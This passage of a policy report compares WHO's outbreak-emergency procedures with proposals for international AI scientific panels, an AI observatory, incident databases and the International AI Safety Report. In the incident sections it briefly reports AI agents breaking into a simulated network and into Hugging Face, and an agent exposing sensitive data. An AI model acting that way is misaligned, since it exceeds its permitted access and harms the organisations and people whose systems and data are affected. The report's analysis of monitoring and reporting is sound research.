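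The Director-General moved much faster in the next large Ebola emergency, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda in 2026. Tedros declared it on 17 May, the day before WHO's annual assembly opened, according to allAfrica. The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* quotes him as dating the declaration to 18 May and saying that no Director-General had ever declared an emergency before convening the committee. The Regulations allow the declaration to come first if the affected states agree, and both did. The committee met on 19 May to advise on recommendations.

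WHO's *Africa* (2026), the text of the declaration, lists eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri, and two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital, found on 15 and 16 May. It notes "significant uncertainties" about the true numbers and cites signs of a much larger hidden outbreak as a reason to declare an emergency, whereas in 2014 similar uncertainty had been a reason to wait. The early declaration did not bring the outbreak to a quick end. There was heavy fighting in the region, and this type of Ebola had no approved vaccine. On 27 November WHO (2026) updated its recommendations after the committee met again.

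### All or nothing

Critics of the system object that an emergency declaration is all or nothing. Until the Director-General is ready to declare an emergency, nothing official distinguishes a growing danger from a local outbreak. An intermediate alert would be less drastic, so it could rest on weaker evidence.

Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) replied that a softer signal already existed. The Director-General can convene the Emergency Committee without declaring an emergency, and a meeting draws attention and produces advice. Chan had convened it nine times for MERS but did not do so for Ebola until August 2014, and Chatham House faulted the reviewers for not asking why.

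The reply is a good one for 2014, because leaders who leave one mild signal unused might leave another unused too. It works less well for January 2020, when the committee did meet and governments heard that there was no emergency yet. A formal middle level would have given the committee's divided members something to agree on. It might also have let a hesitant Director-General stop at that level.

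### The price of reporting

During the Ebola epidemic, more than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had done so and considered them in breach of the Regulations. Very few told WHO about their restrictions, and some gave no justification when WHO asked for one. The affected countries lost income and had trouble bringing in health workers and supplies, so other governments could see that reporting an outbreak honestly could hurt a country.

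The panel suggested insurance that would pay out when a country reports an outbreak, and sanctions for states that impose unjustified restrictions. States still face no penalty under the amended Regulations. Outbreaks have become harder to hide, which is a more practical defence. If WHO can learn of an outbreak from a news site within a day, a government gains little by staying silent and loses trust.

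Limits on travel restrictions protect the country that reports an outbreak, but they can also slow the response in other countries. Several places that handled COVID-19 well began screening travellers in the first days of January, and a government facing an unknown virus has good reason to want to go further. Yet on 30 January the Emergency Committee recommended no travel restrictions.

### When a company sees it first

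An AI alert system could copy parts of the WHO's system with little change. Governments could agree in advance on a few broad criteria, such as whether an event is unexpected and whether it could cause harm in other countries. One official could decide whether to issue an alert after hearing from experts, who would not have to agree. Each state could name an office to receive warnings at any hour. With AI, though, the people who have to act may be hospital administrators or rival developers, so that office would need a way to reach them.

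The duty to report is harder to copy for AI. The Regulations place this duty on states, on the assumption that a state with working clinics and laboratories will detect an outbreak on its own territory. WHO also sends its requests for verification to the state. With AI, the company usually sees the event first, and a state can report only what it knows, so an international duty would need national laws that make companies report to their governments. Like the Ebola countries, companies could be hurt by reporting honestly, since they could lose customers or draw the attention of regulators.

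Unofficial routes are also weaker for AI. All three unofficial reports that reached WHO on 31 December 2019 began with notices that Wuhan's health officials had issued because doctors were seeing patients. If a model misbehaves in a company's internal test, there are no patients, and outsiders will learn of it only if an employee or an invited tester speaks up. Once an AI system causes harm outside the company, the situation is more like an imported case of disease, because the victims and their government can report it whether or not the developer does.

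## Proposals for a scientific panel on AI, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, at least five groups of authors designed an international process for reviewing the science of AI on behalf of governments. All of them drew on the IPCC but thought its method would need some change for AI. They disagreed mainly about how involved governments should be in producing the text.

Ho and colleagues made the first proposal in July 2023, for a Commission on Frontier AI. It would be an intergovernmental body whose experts would seek agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. That October, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). Mustafa Suleyman ran the AI company Inflection at the time, and Eric Schmidt had earlier run Google. Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence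 (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the panel's design principles. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., August 2024) argued for two reports from two organisations. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, April 2025) set out a design for a single UN panel while diplomats were negotiating the real one. In October 2025, Bommasani suggested that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should organise agreement among scientists. Robert Trager, an Oxford political scientist, helped write three of the five proposals, which differ a good deal.

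| Design | What it would assess | Who would sit on it | How often it would report | Does it claim to warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Experts from many countries, under an intergovernmental body | Left open | No, but it should help states prepare before harm occurs |
| IPAIS | What AI can do, where it is heading, safety and security risks | Computer scientists and other experts from around the world | "Regularly" | Yes, in the newspaper article that launched it |
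| Two-report plan: UN report | A wide range of AI risks and benefits | Scientists working with member states | Every few years | No |
| Two-report plan: separate report | Risks of advanced AI only | Independent academics | At least once a year | Forecasts and scenarios, but no alerts |
| Oxford proposal for a UN panel | Capabilities and risks, social effects, access to AI, sustainable development | 15–20 independent experts, four working groups and a council of 40 states | Yearly and half-yearly, plus special reports | No, though special reports could carry urgent news |
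| NeurIPS | Technical questions that policy depends on | AI researchers | Yearly, at the conference | No |

None of these authors settled who would pay. Suleyman and Schmidt expected IPAIS to be "cheap to run" because it would focus narrowly on what AI can do and how fast it is improving. The design principles call for a stable funding base that would leave the panel free to reach its own conclusions, but leave the source of the money to be decided later. Pouget and colleagues thought the source would depend on the host, and suggested mixing government and charitable money so that no funder could end the project. Low running costs don't guarantee enough funding. The IPCC has had shortfalls even though its authors work unpaid.

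### A panel that would also warn

Suleyman and Schmidt wanted IPAIS to answer factual questions about which models exist, what they can do, who is using them and where, and what they might be able to do in three years. Scientists would run the panel without doing primary research or recommending policies. In their article, Suleyman and Schmidt promised that the panel would provide "a long-term monitoring and early-warning function" and common standards for reporting on AI.

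The longer list of principles does not include an early-warning function, but Suleyman and colleagues kept the regular assessments and the estimates of how soon AI would advance. They described the panel's first task as "purely fact-finding".

IPAIS could have warned of some dangers, because experts who review published research can forecast, for example, that models will be able to do something dangerous in three years. Such a forecast gives governments time to prepare. But if a company had discovered that its newest model could already do it, IPAIS would have depended on the company choosing to share that discovery. Otherwise, it would have worked from public information. Neither text sets a deadline or standard of evidence for an alert, or names anyone who must receive it.

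The principles also include a promise to protect companies' intellectual property, so that companies feel comfortable sharing details. WHO makes a similar promise to states that report outbreaks, but its rules list the cases in which it lapses. IPAIS would have needed such a list, because other people may need to know what a company keeps secret.

Two of the seven authors ran AI companies that the panel would assess, and Schmidt had run a third, so readers had reason to ask whose interests the panel would serve. A developer can easily accept a panel that has no regulatory powers and respects trade secrets. Suleyman and Schmidt argued that the panel could avoid conflicts of interest by staying out of research and policy. That may keep its members honest, but companies could still choose which results to send. On the other hand, people inside the companies know best what evidence exists, and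 nothing in the design favours one developer over another.

Morse and colleagues were stricter about industry. They would bar current employees of companies or governments from the main committee, along with anyone earning significant consulting fees from either, but would allow former employees. Each of the four working groups could include up to three experts with industry ties. Companies would also have an advisory council that met the committee at least three times a year, on the theory that they would share more if asked regularly. The committee could then draw on companies' knowledge while keeping their staff away from the final draft, but disclosure would still be voluntary.

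### The fear of one official view

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposed the idea. In *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, a response to Schmidt's campaign, its senior fellow James Broughel argued that official statements from bodies like the IPCC push scientists towards "artificial consensuses" and marginalise sceptics, and that IPCC reports are too pessimistic. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, which the institute published after Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023, added that governments can fill author teams with scientists who share their ideology, and that an AI panel might grow into a body that approves models before companies can sell them.

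The last of these fears doesn't apply to IPAIS, because its principles rule out regulatory authority. A government could still use a panel's findings to justify regulation, but it could do the same with any research. The IPCC's record on temperature or sea level doesn't support the charge of pessimism either.

The complaint about conformity is more serious, partly because people who worry about extreme dangers share it. Bommasani admires the IPCC but concedes that its search for agreement may lead authors to omit or play down extreme possibilities, which he says are the subjects AI experts disagree on most. So an AI panel might silence both the sceptics whom Broughel wants to protect and the scientists who expect a catastrophe.

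One remedy is to publish the experts' disagreements. In the Oxford proposal, Morse and colleagues ask the experts to include "all credible positions" and allow any state on the council to add a dissenting footnote. This would make a report fairer and quicker to write, since the experts would not have to agree first. But somebody must still decide which positions are credible, and a minister who reads four of them may not know which to act on. To be of much use as a warning, such a report would need something like the IPCC's likelihood scale.

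### Whether AI has enough settled science

Ho and colleagues raised the most basic objection to an "IPCC for AI" against the Commission they had proposed. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin compared with the roughly 14,000 papers behind the IPCC's recent assessment of the physical climate, and the technology was moving too fast for anyone to predict its abilities with confidence. They also saw a political risk if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, because AI lacked the mature science that helps keep political interests out of the text.

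They proposed a modest role for the Commission. It could run conferences, publish lists of questions that need research, and write a shared conceptual framework, as the UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES had done. But they reasonably doubted that a Commission with members from every region could build a real consensus, and suggested that the pace of AI might call for nimbler advisory panels with less official standing.

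Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely, and reached agreement only through sustained effort. He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it, and forming a consensus about it. In his view, researchers were already producing evidence, and the Safety Report summarised it well and should stick to that, but nobody was forming a consensus. He wrote the paper before the UN formed its Panel. In a footnote he sets the Panel aside because its function was still unclear and, more importantly, because President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might have put its role in jeopardy.

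He proposes NeurIPS because AI researchers already go there, more than 16,000 of them in 2024. He argues that AI summits are too political. At one in 2023, the American vice-president Kamala Harris said she wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", and at another in 2025, her successor, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

Bommasani proposes three cheap trials:

- a working group that meets all year and presents its conclusions at the December conference
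- a special track, for one year, for papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence
- a public debate, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference

The surveys could be the most useful of these for policymakers because they would show how many scientists hold each view, while a negotiated text shows only what everyone could accept.

Bommasani would start with narrow questions, such as which tests of AI models are valid, what they cost to run, and how to decide which models a regulation should cover. President Biden's executive order on AI used the amount of computation in training, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some researchers support such thresholds, some call them a poor guide to risk, and others would combine them with different measures. These researchers might still agree on what evidence would settle the question. Bommasani cites as a precedent the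 debate about releasing models openly, where experts broadly agreed to judge the risk by how much a release adds to existing dangers, although they still disagreed about how much it adds.

He is probably right about measurement. Predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive is harder, and better tests of today's models may not be enough to do it.

Bommasani also answers two objections to NeurIPS itself. Some researchers think a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and he replies that NeurIPS has widened its scope many times and already accepts papers on the subject. He acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on AI companies for funding and that they are well represented among its leaders. He thinks it can manage this the way it handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. That comparison is weak because a reviewer can withdraw from a paper that poses a conflict, but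 the conference would still depend on its sponsors.

### The case for two reports

An ideal assessment of AI would be annual, rigorous, up to date and broad, and governments everywhere would accept it. Pouget and colleagues argue that no single organisation can manage all of this, because the aims conflict:

- Many governments care more about missing the benefits of AI than about extreme risks, so a narrow report would lose their support. A broad one would be slower and give countries more to quarrel over.
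- Peer-reviewed papers are the most reliable evidence, but much of the newest information comes from companies or from papers that nobody has formally reviewed.
- Independent scientists can work quickly and discuss uncertain futures. Governments are more likely to accept a text that they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and may weaken the findings.

One proposal is to produce two separate reports rather than seek a compromise. The UN would produce a broad report on risks and benefits over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. The slow process would give the officials negotiating the text time to get to know the subject and each other. A different organisation would publish a report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI alone. Independent academics would control the text, and governments might only endorse the list of questions.

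Pouget and colleagues also considered lighter versions of the UN report. IPBES accepts a wider range of sources than the IPCC, including government reports and indigenous knowledge, and its member states normally check the summary in less detail. In the UN's committee on atomic radiation, governments supply data and comment on drafts but don't approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought the committee's model would suit AI less well, because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions, which a panel on AI could not do.

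The faster report needed a permanent host, and each of the three candidates had a drawback. The network of AI safety institutes had the technical staff, but few countries belonged to it and China did not. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had long experience producing yearly expert reports, but China was not a member of it either. The International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations, was more independent and inclusive, but usually raised its money project by project.

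The host would also need information from companies. Pouget and colleagues suggested using trusted intermediaries to collect test results and usage data from developers and remove sensitive details before passing them on. Safety institutes could do this. Of the ideas in the five proposals, this one deals most directly with evidence that outsiders can't see, although the paper leaves open what would make companies take part.

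Bommasani writes that parallel efforts are usually harmless in research but can damage consensus by splitting the community that is trying to reach it. This counts against any plan for two reports. A government that disliked one report could also quote the other. Pouget and colleagues would reduce the risk by having the UN formally request the faster report as evidence for its own, and by letting the two teams share experts. They would not let either team wait for the other before publishing, or press the teams to make their findings match.

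The separation has a clear advantage for warnings, because a dispute among 193 governments could not delay the faster report. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that many researchers wanted such a report to continue, and that one Oxford group wanted safety institutes to produce it jointly. Pouget and colleagues solved the problem of a report that takes five years, but a yearly report is still too slow for a danger that develops in five weeks. If new findings are equally likely to appear on any day of the year, they will wait six months on average for the next edition, not counting the time needed to assess them.

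### A vote in place of a veto

Morse and colleagues thought that one UN body could be both inclusive and fast if it changed how governments approve its text. They were responding to a March 2025 UN draft that proposed an advisory committee of 40 people serving in a personal capacity. They suggested giving the 40 seats to states instead, for three-year terms, and guaranteeing places for the leading AI countries.

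Under their plan, the experts would write the annual report and the council of states would review it. Changing the wording or approving the whole text would need a two-thirds majority, which is 27 votes with 40 members. It would therefore take 14 governments to stop publication by refusing to agree, whereas in the IPCC one government can do so. A state that lost the vote could record its disagreement in a footnote.

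The rule would save time, but under the Oxford plan it would also let 27 governments rewrite a finding against the experts' wishes. Bommasani notes that IPCC scientists, by contrast, can veto changes to the summary that do not reflect the science. The Oxford plan allows such rewrites so that states can intervene on matters of broad concern. A majority of that size might be hard to assemble for a false statement, but it would be easier to assemble for a vague one.

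The annual report would build on the work of four working groups, each with 15 to 20 experts. Each group would publish a report and an update six months later, which would cut the average wait for a new finding to about three months. The groups could also write special reports on urgent topics more quickly. The group's chair would have the final say on the topic, and the group would publish a preliminary draft as soon as its members approved it, without waiting for any government.

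A special report of this kind comes closer to a usable warning than anything else in the five designs, though it would still need a rule about which signals call for one and someone with a duty to read it. It also makes the disagreement with Pouget and colleagues narrower than it seems, because both groups keep governments away from the urgent text. Pouget and colleagues would give that text to a separate organisation, while the other group would publish it before the vote. Pouget and colleagues feared that a UN body doing both jobs would lose speed, focus and independence. Whether internal rules can prevent that depends on how firmly the body's experts keep to them when a large state objects.

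### Which ideas governments adopted

The UN's proposal for a scientific panel on AI began with an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in 2023. According to the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), an agreement that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 included two of the advisory body's final recommendations, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Costa Rica and Spain then led difficult negotiations over the details, which ended in a resolution in August 2025.

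Two separate reports now exist, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, and Bengio is a leading scientist on both. The UN Panel publishes every year and governments don't approve its text, so it is closer to the radiation committee they had advised against than to the slow, government-approved body they had proposed. The Panel can also issue short briefs between annual reports, much like the special reports in the Oxford proposal. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, since the UN's draft of March 2025 already called for yearly reports and timely outputs.

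Governments left out the council of states that the Oxford proposal included. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel, and that richer countries strongly opposed it. Oweke had been on one side of this dispute, representing a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but he notes that four of its 40 experts have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. The Oxford rule would have kept those four off the main committee.

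Morse and colleagues also wanted the annual report to come out in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Panel follows that timetable. The Tech Policy Press article *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that this puts scientists on a political calendar they do not control. A fixed date guarantees the report an audience, but a danger may need attention before the meeting.

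## The Global AI Observatory proposal and existing incident databases

An observatory's staff can notice a change without waiting for a summit or an annual report. In July 2023, three months before Suleyman and Schmidt called for an AI panel, Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and four co-authors proposed a global observatory in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. Mulgan is a professor of public policy at University College London, and Malone directs MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence. The group considered it a paradox that people knew so little about what was happening in a field built on data.

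### What the observatory would do

The proposal lists six tasks:

- **Incident database.** Staff would record incidents from every country in a standard format, including the system's purpose and how its developer trained and tested it. One example is AI that helps someone create a dangerous pathogen.
- **Registry of systems.** It would cover the systems that matter most, judged by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and what is at stake. Ideally the observatory would also set rules for outsiders' access to models.
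- **Shared indicators.** These would include spending on AI, where it takes place and what people use AI for.
- **Working groups.** Experts on jobs, education, media and health care would collect data and make forecasts, covering benefits as well as harms.
- **Policy options.** The observatory could draft model laws for countries to adapt.
- **Annual report.** It would include predictions and scenarios, mainly for technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

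*The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version of the proposal by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, leaves out the shared indicators and the policy options. Dropping the model laws makes sense, because in both versions the observatory is meant to concentrate on facts and leave prescriptions to governments.

Both versions name the IPCC as the model, and the working groups and annual report do resemble it. The incident database, registry and indicators would require a different kind of work. If nobody has published a study on a question, IPCC authors can only point out the gap. Observatory staff would choose what to count and count it the same way for years, as the British staff at Halley did with ozone, so they might notice a change before anyone had written a paper about it.

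The observatory would get its data from governments, companies and bodies such as the OECD, which already collect some of it, and from thousands of scientists and members of the public. Mulgan and colleagues also suggest rewarding whistleblowers, as the US government does, but they do not propose legally requiring companies to report.

The Global AI Observatory proposal doesn't name a host. Governments, universities and scientific bodies would be members and nominate the experts. Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), a companion plan, would put the observatory inside an existing neutral organisation, since a new global body would take time to set up. The observatory would update its reports as close to real time as possible, so that governments could respond before significant harm occurred.

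The Carnegie plan would give a separate body limited powers to enforce standards. The observatory's reports would still help others judge whether AI systems met those standards, so companies would have a reason to be careful about what they tell the observatory.

### How an event gets into a database

Parts of the proposed incident database already exist. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects events from the news, and the AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and has human editors review them.

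The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor automatically classifies news events. A news-monitoring company groups articles about the same event, and the OECD's system receives about 1,000 events a day that involve AI. A small language model removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label.

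Finally, a model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and merges any that match. The OECD gives two different averages for the number of incidents and hazards this produces, about 10 a day and 30 a day. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate. It plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions.

The results can be odd. One entry dated 1 December 2026 combined cyberattacks on the Canadian government with a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network in Britain. The system labelled this entry an incident and counted the test break-in as actual harm. A second entry that day appears to cover the same Canadian attack. Entries labelled as hazards that day included a former OpenAI researcher's prediction of a collapse in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit.

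Editors at the AI Incident Database avoid many such mistakes, but they work more slowly and see more of the English-language press, so they also search for incidents they have missed. Atherton (2026) describes in *AI Incident Roundup* how reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo led him to go back through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

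Databases can record an incident long after it happens. One entry from the same three months concerns Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that delays of days to months make such databases a poor tool for emergencies.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
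| Main source | News in many languages | Submissions and editors' searches, mostly of news |
| Who decides what counts | Language models | Human editors |
| Yearly or monthly figures | 435 incidents in January 2026, a record at the time | 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 |
| Size | About 19,500 incidents and hazards by December 2026 | Entries numbered up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 |

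The yearly and monthly figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which finds a sharp rise in both collections.

Classifying the entries by severity is harder than counting them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts separately rated ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is tiny, but a chart of "severe" incidents depends on this judgement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, so automation may not be the main problem.

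### What the counts leave out

Incident databases can list one event many times or cover thousands of people in a single entry. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but only one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. In the AI Incident Database, two of the 12 entries for 2025 accounted for nearly all of an estimated 10,000 to 110,000 harms.

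In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged both collections with a third, AIAAIC, and screened out events without actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, including 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The monitor's total is about three times as high, partly because it includes hazards.

Journalists also miss some kinds of harm almost entirely. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, points out that dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly and rarely produces an event that anyone would report.

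Even a perfect list of reported incidents would lack a denominator, a measure of how much people used AI. If people used AI systems 100 million times in one year and 300 million times in the next, while reported incidents rose from 100 to 200, reports per million uses would fall by a third and AI would seem to have become safer.

But Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how many of the harmful incidents someone reports. Suppose that 10% of incidents were reported in the first year. There were then 1,000 incidents, or 10 per million uses. The second year depends on what happened to reporting:

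| Share of incidents reported in the second year | Actual incidents | Incidents per million uses | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 3.3 | Two-thirds lower |
| 10% | 2,000 | 6.7 | One-third lower |
| 5% | 4,000 | 13.3 | One-third higher |

The same 200 reports fit all three rows. AI became safer per use only if the share of incidents reported stayed above 6.7%, and nobody can learn that share from the reports themselves. The share could plausibly rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Even if the share stayed at 10%, which would mean each use became safer, the number of incidents still doubled.

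The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But that share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about chip makers' profits, so it is weak evidence about safety.

To find a better denominator for the chatbot cases, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about a third, even though the number rose by two-thirds.

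This estimate is rough. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they found a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen, a 10% probability that the trend was worsening, and no clear answer for the rest. They relied heavily on figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, and assumed that other chatbots and their users behaved similarly. The incident databases could not show how much people used chatbots, so the researchers needed a company's own data to judge whether its product was getting safer.

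### Failures inside a developer's own tests

An observatory that relied only on public data would learn of a failure in a developer's internal test only if somebody revealed it. The OECD monitor could list the break-in at the simulated network because the press had reported it. Similarly, the AI Incident Database has an entry for an AI agent inside Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it. Outside victims can also report a failure, as the AI platform Hugging Face could after OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026.

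Public entries also lack the details that would explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists these as activity logs, facts about the system and information about the tools it used. Developers can collect all of this, but when they don't share it, outsiders can sort incidents into broad types but can't find their causes.

Companies seldom report AI incidents to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that companies had reported only 33 of them, under 2%. Some companies may have announced incidents elsewhere, and the study excludes private firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. However, it covers only incidents that had already become public, so it leaves out failures that stayed secret.

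### Whether the data must come before the rules

Mulgan and colleagues call the observatory a "necessary condition" for more serious regulation, because governments cannot sensibly regulate what they don't understand. In the magazine *Noema*, Mulgan and Siddarth add that shared facts would let each country set its own priorities. They expected China to restrict what language models may say and the United States to want as much freedom as possible, though both could use the same figures.

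The argument is convincing for rules that depend on a trend. A government considering whether to restrict chatbots for people in distress, for example, needs to know whether harm per conversation is rising or falling. The argument is less convincing for regulation in general, because governments agreed to cut CFCs before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole.

The main objection is that companies will not supply the data unless the law makes them. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, attributes the shortage of open reporting to hesitant organisations and a lack of incentives, and says that voluntary databases receive too few reports from critical infrastructure. If this is right, the plan is circular, because governments would need the data to regulate but could not get it without regulating. Casper and colleagues'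 proposal that the first rules should simply require evidence would solve this problem.

Whistleblowers could help, but they need legal protection because an observatory cannot stop employers from suing or firing them. The best-known American whistleblower schemes also rely on government enforcement, since they pay rewards out of money that the government recovers from offenders.

The objection is slightly overstated, since OpenAI published its figures on suicidal users without any apparent legal duty. As of May 2026, however, Google had released nothing comparable for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot. When each company decides what to publish and when, nobody can compare companies or track long-term trends, which are the main purposes of an observatory.

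A legal duty to disclose also has to cover the right information. Publicly traded American companies must already disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which an AI system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that harmed society more broadly, for example through disinformation. Newer laws in the European Union and California require some developers to report serious AI incidents to the authorities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the authorities have no duty to publish these reports, so a company could comply fully without adding anything to a public observatory.

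## The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report reviews published research, as IPCC reports do, but takes months rather than years to complete. It does not collect incident data or test AI systems. It began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the European Union, the United Nations and the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Britain, as host, set up a secretariat and commissioned Bengio to deliver the report. The guiding principles the UK government announced drew on the practice of bodies such as the IPCC.

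Nobody had yet promised a series of reports. Under the UK government's published procedures, the first report would come out in two instalments, in the second and fourth quarters of 2024, and the secretariat would explore options for later years. The interim instalment appeared on 17 May 2024, according to *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, a notice from the British trade association techUK. The full version followed in January 2025, about a month behind schedule.

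| Publication | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | The same, in more depth |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risks |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |

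The interim report and both full editions came out shortly before the international AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, so ministers had a reason to read them.

### Who writes it and who decides

Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel that governments had nominated, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept.

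Governments take part mainly through the advisory panel, whose members "provided technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues. Members can tell the writers that they have misread a study, but they cannot veto a sentence. The procedures give the Chair ultimate responsibility and the final decision. This is closer to WHO's emergency procedure, in which experts advise and one person decides, than to the IPCC's approval session. The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any government or the Chair.

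The report also has looser rules of evidence than the IPCC. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) explains that AI moves too fast for the report to rely on peer-reviewed work alone. A source should describe its methods clearly, state their limits and discuss possible objections. It should also have been influential among scientists, which is hard for a warning based on a new finding because the finding has had no time to become influential.

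Many of the sources come from the companies whose products are under review. The Key Updates put an asterisk beside anything an AI company published, and beside preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. For example, there is an asterisk beside the evidence that attackers now succeed slightly less often in getting round safeguards. This helps readers see which claims rest on a developer's word, though it doesn't reveal what developers chose not to publish.

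For the interim report, Bengio and the secretariat tried to bring the advisory panel to a consensus and let any member who still disagreed put an objection on record. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member, did so, in a short section headed "Differing views". The contents pages of the two full editions list no such section. Disagreement appears in the main text instead. The interim report, for example, says that experts disagree about how plausible loss of control is and when it might happen. A reader can't tell from such a sentence whether the experts are evenly split or two disagree with everyone else.

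### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of the panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to a summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). The countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The panel for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), included the same 29 countries and the United States, represented by Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed around the launch of the 2026 edition that the United States had declined to support it.

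The 2026 edition describes its panel as nominees of "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct, since 29 countries and three organisations make 32, but the wording makes the drop from the previous year's 30 countries easy to miss. The second Key Update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), still gave the number of countries as 30 in November 2025.

Governments that back the report nominate an adviser but do not endorse the findings, so their backing means less than it does for the IPCC. The writers also lost little expertise through the American government's absence. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. The absence matters more when someone has to act on a warning. Panel members also have the job of promoting the findings in their own countries,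 according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice updated in July 2025. The American government, which has the most influence over the leading developers, no longer has a member to do that.

The series also depends heavily on the UK government. In January 2025 the government committed to providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home", and said that Bengio would stay on as Chair for that year (UK government, 2025). A year later he was still Chair, and Britain's AI Security Institute still shared the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended keeping the British-led process going at least until others were established. The temporary arrangement has spared the writers a negotiation over hosts.

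### How old the evidence is

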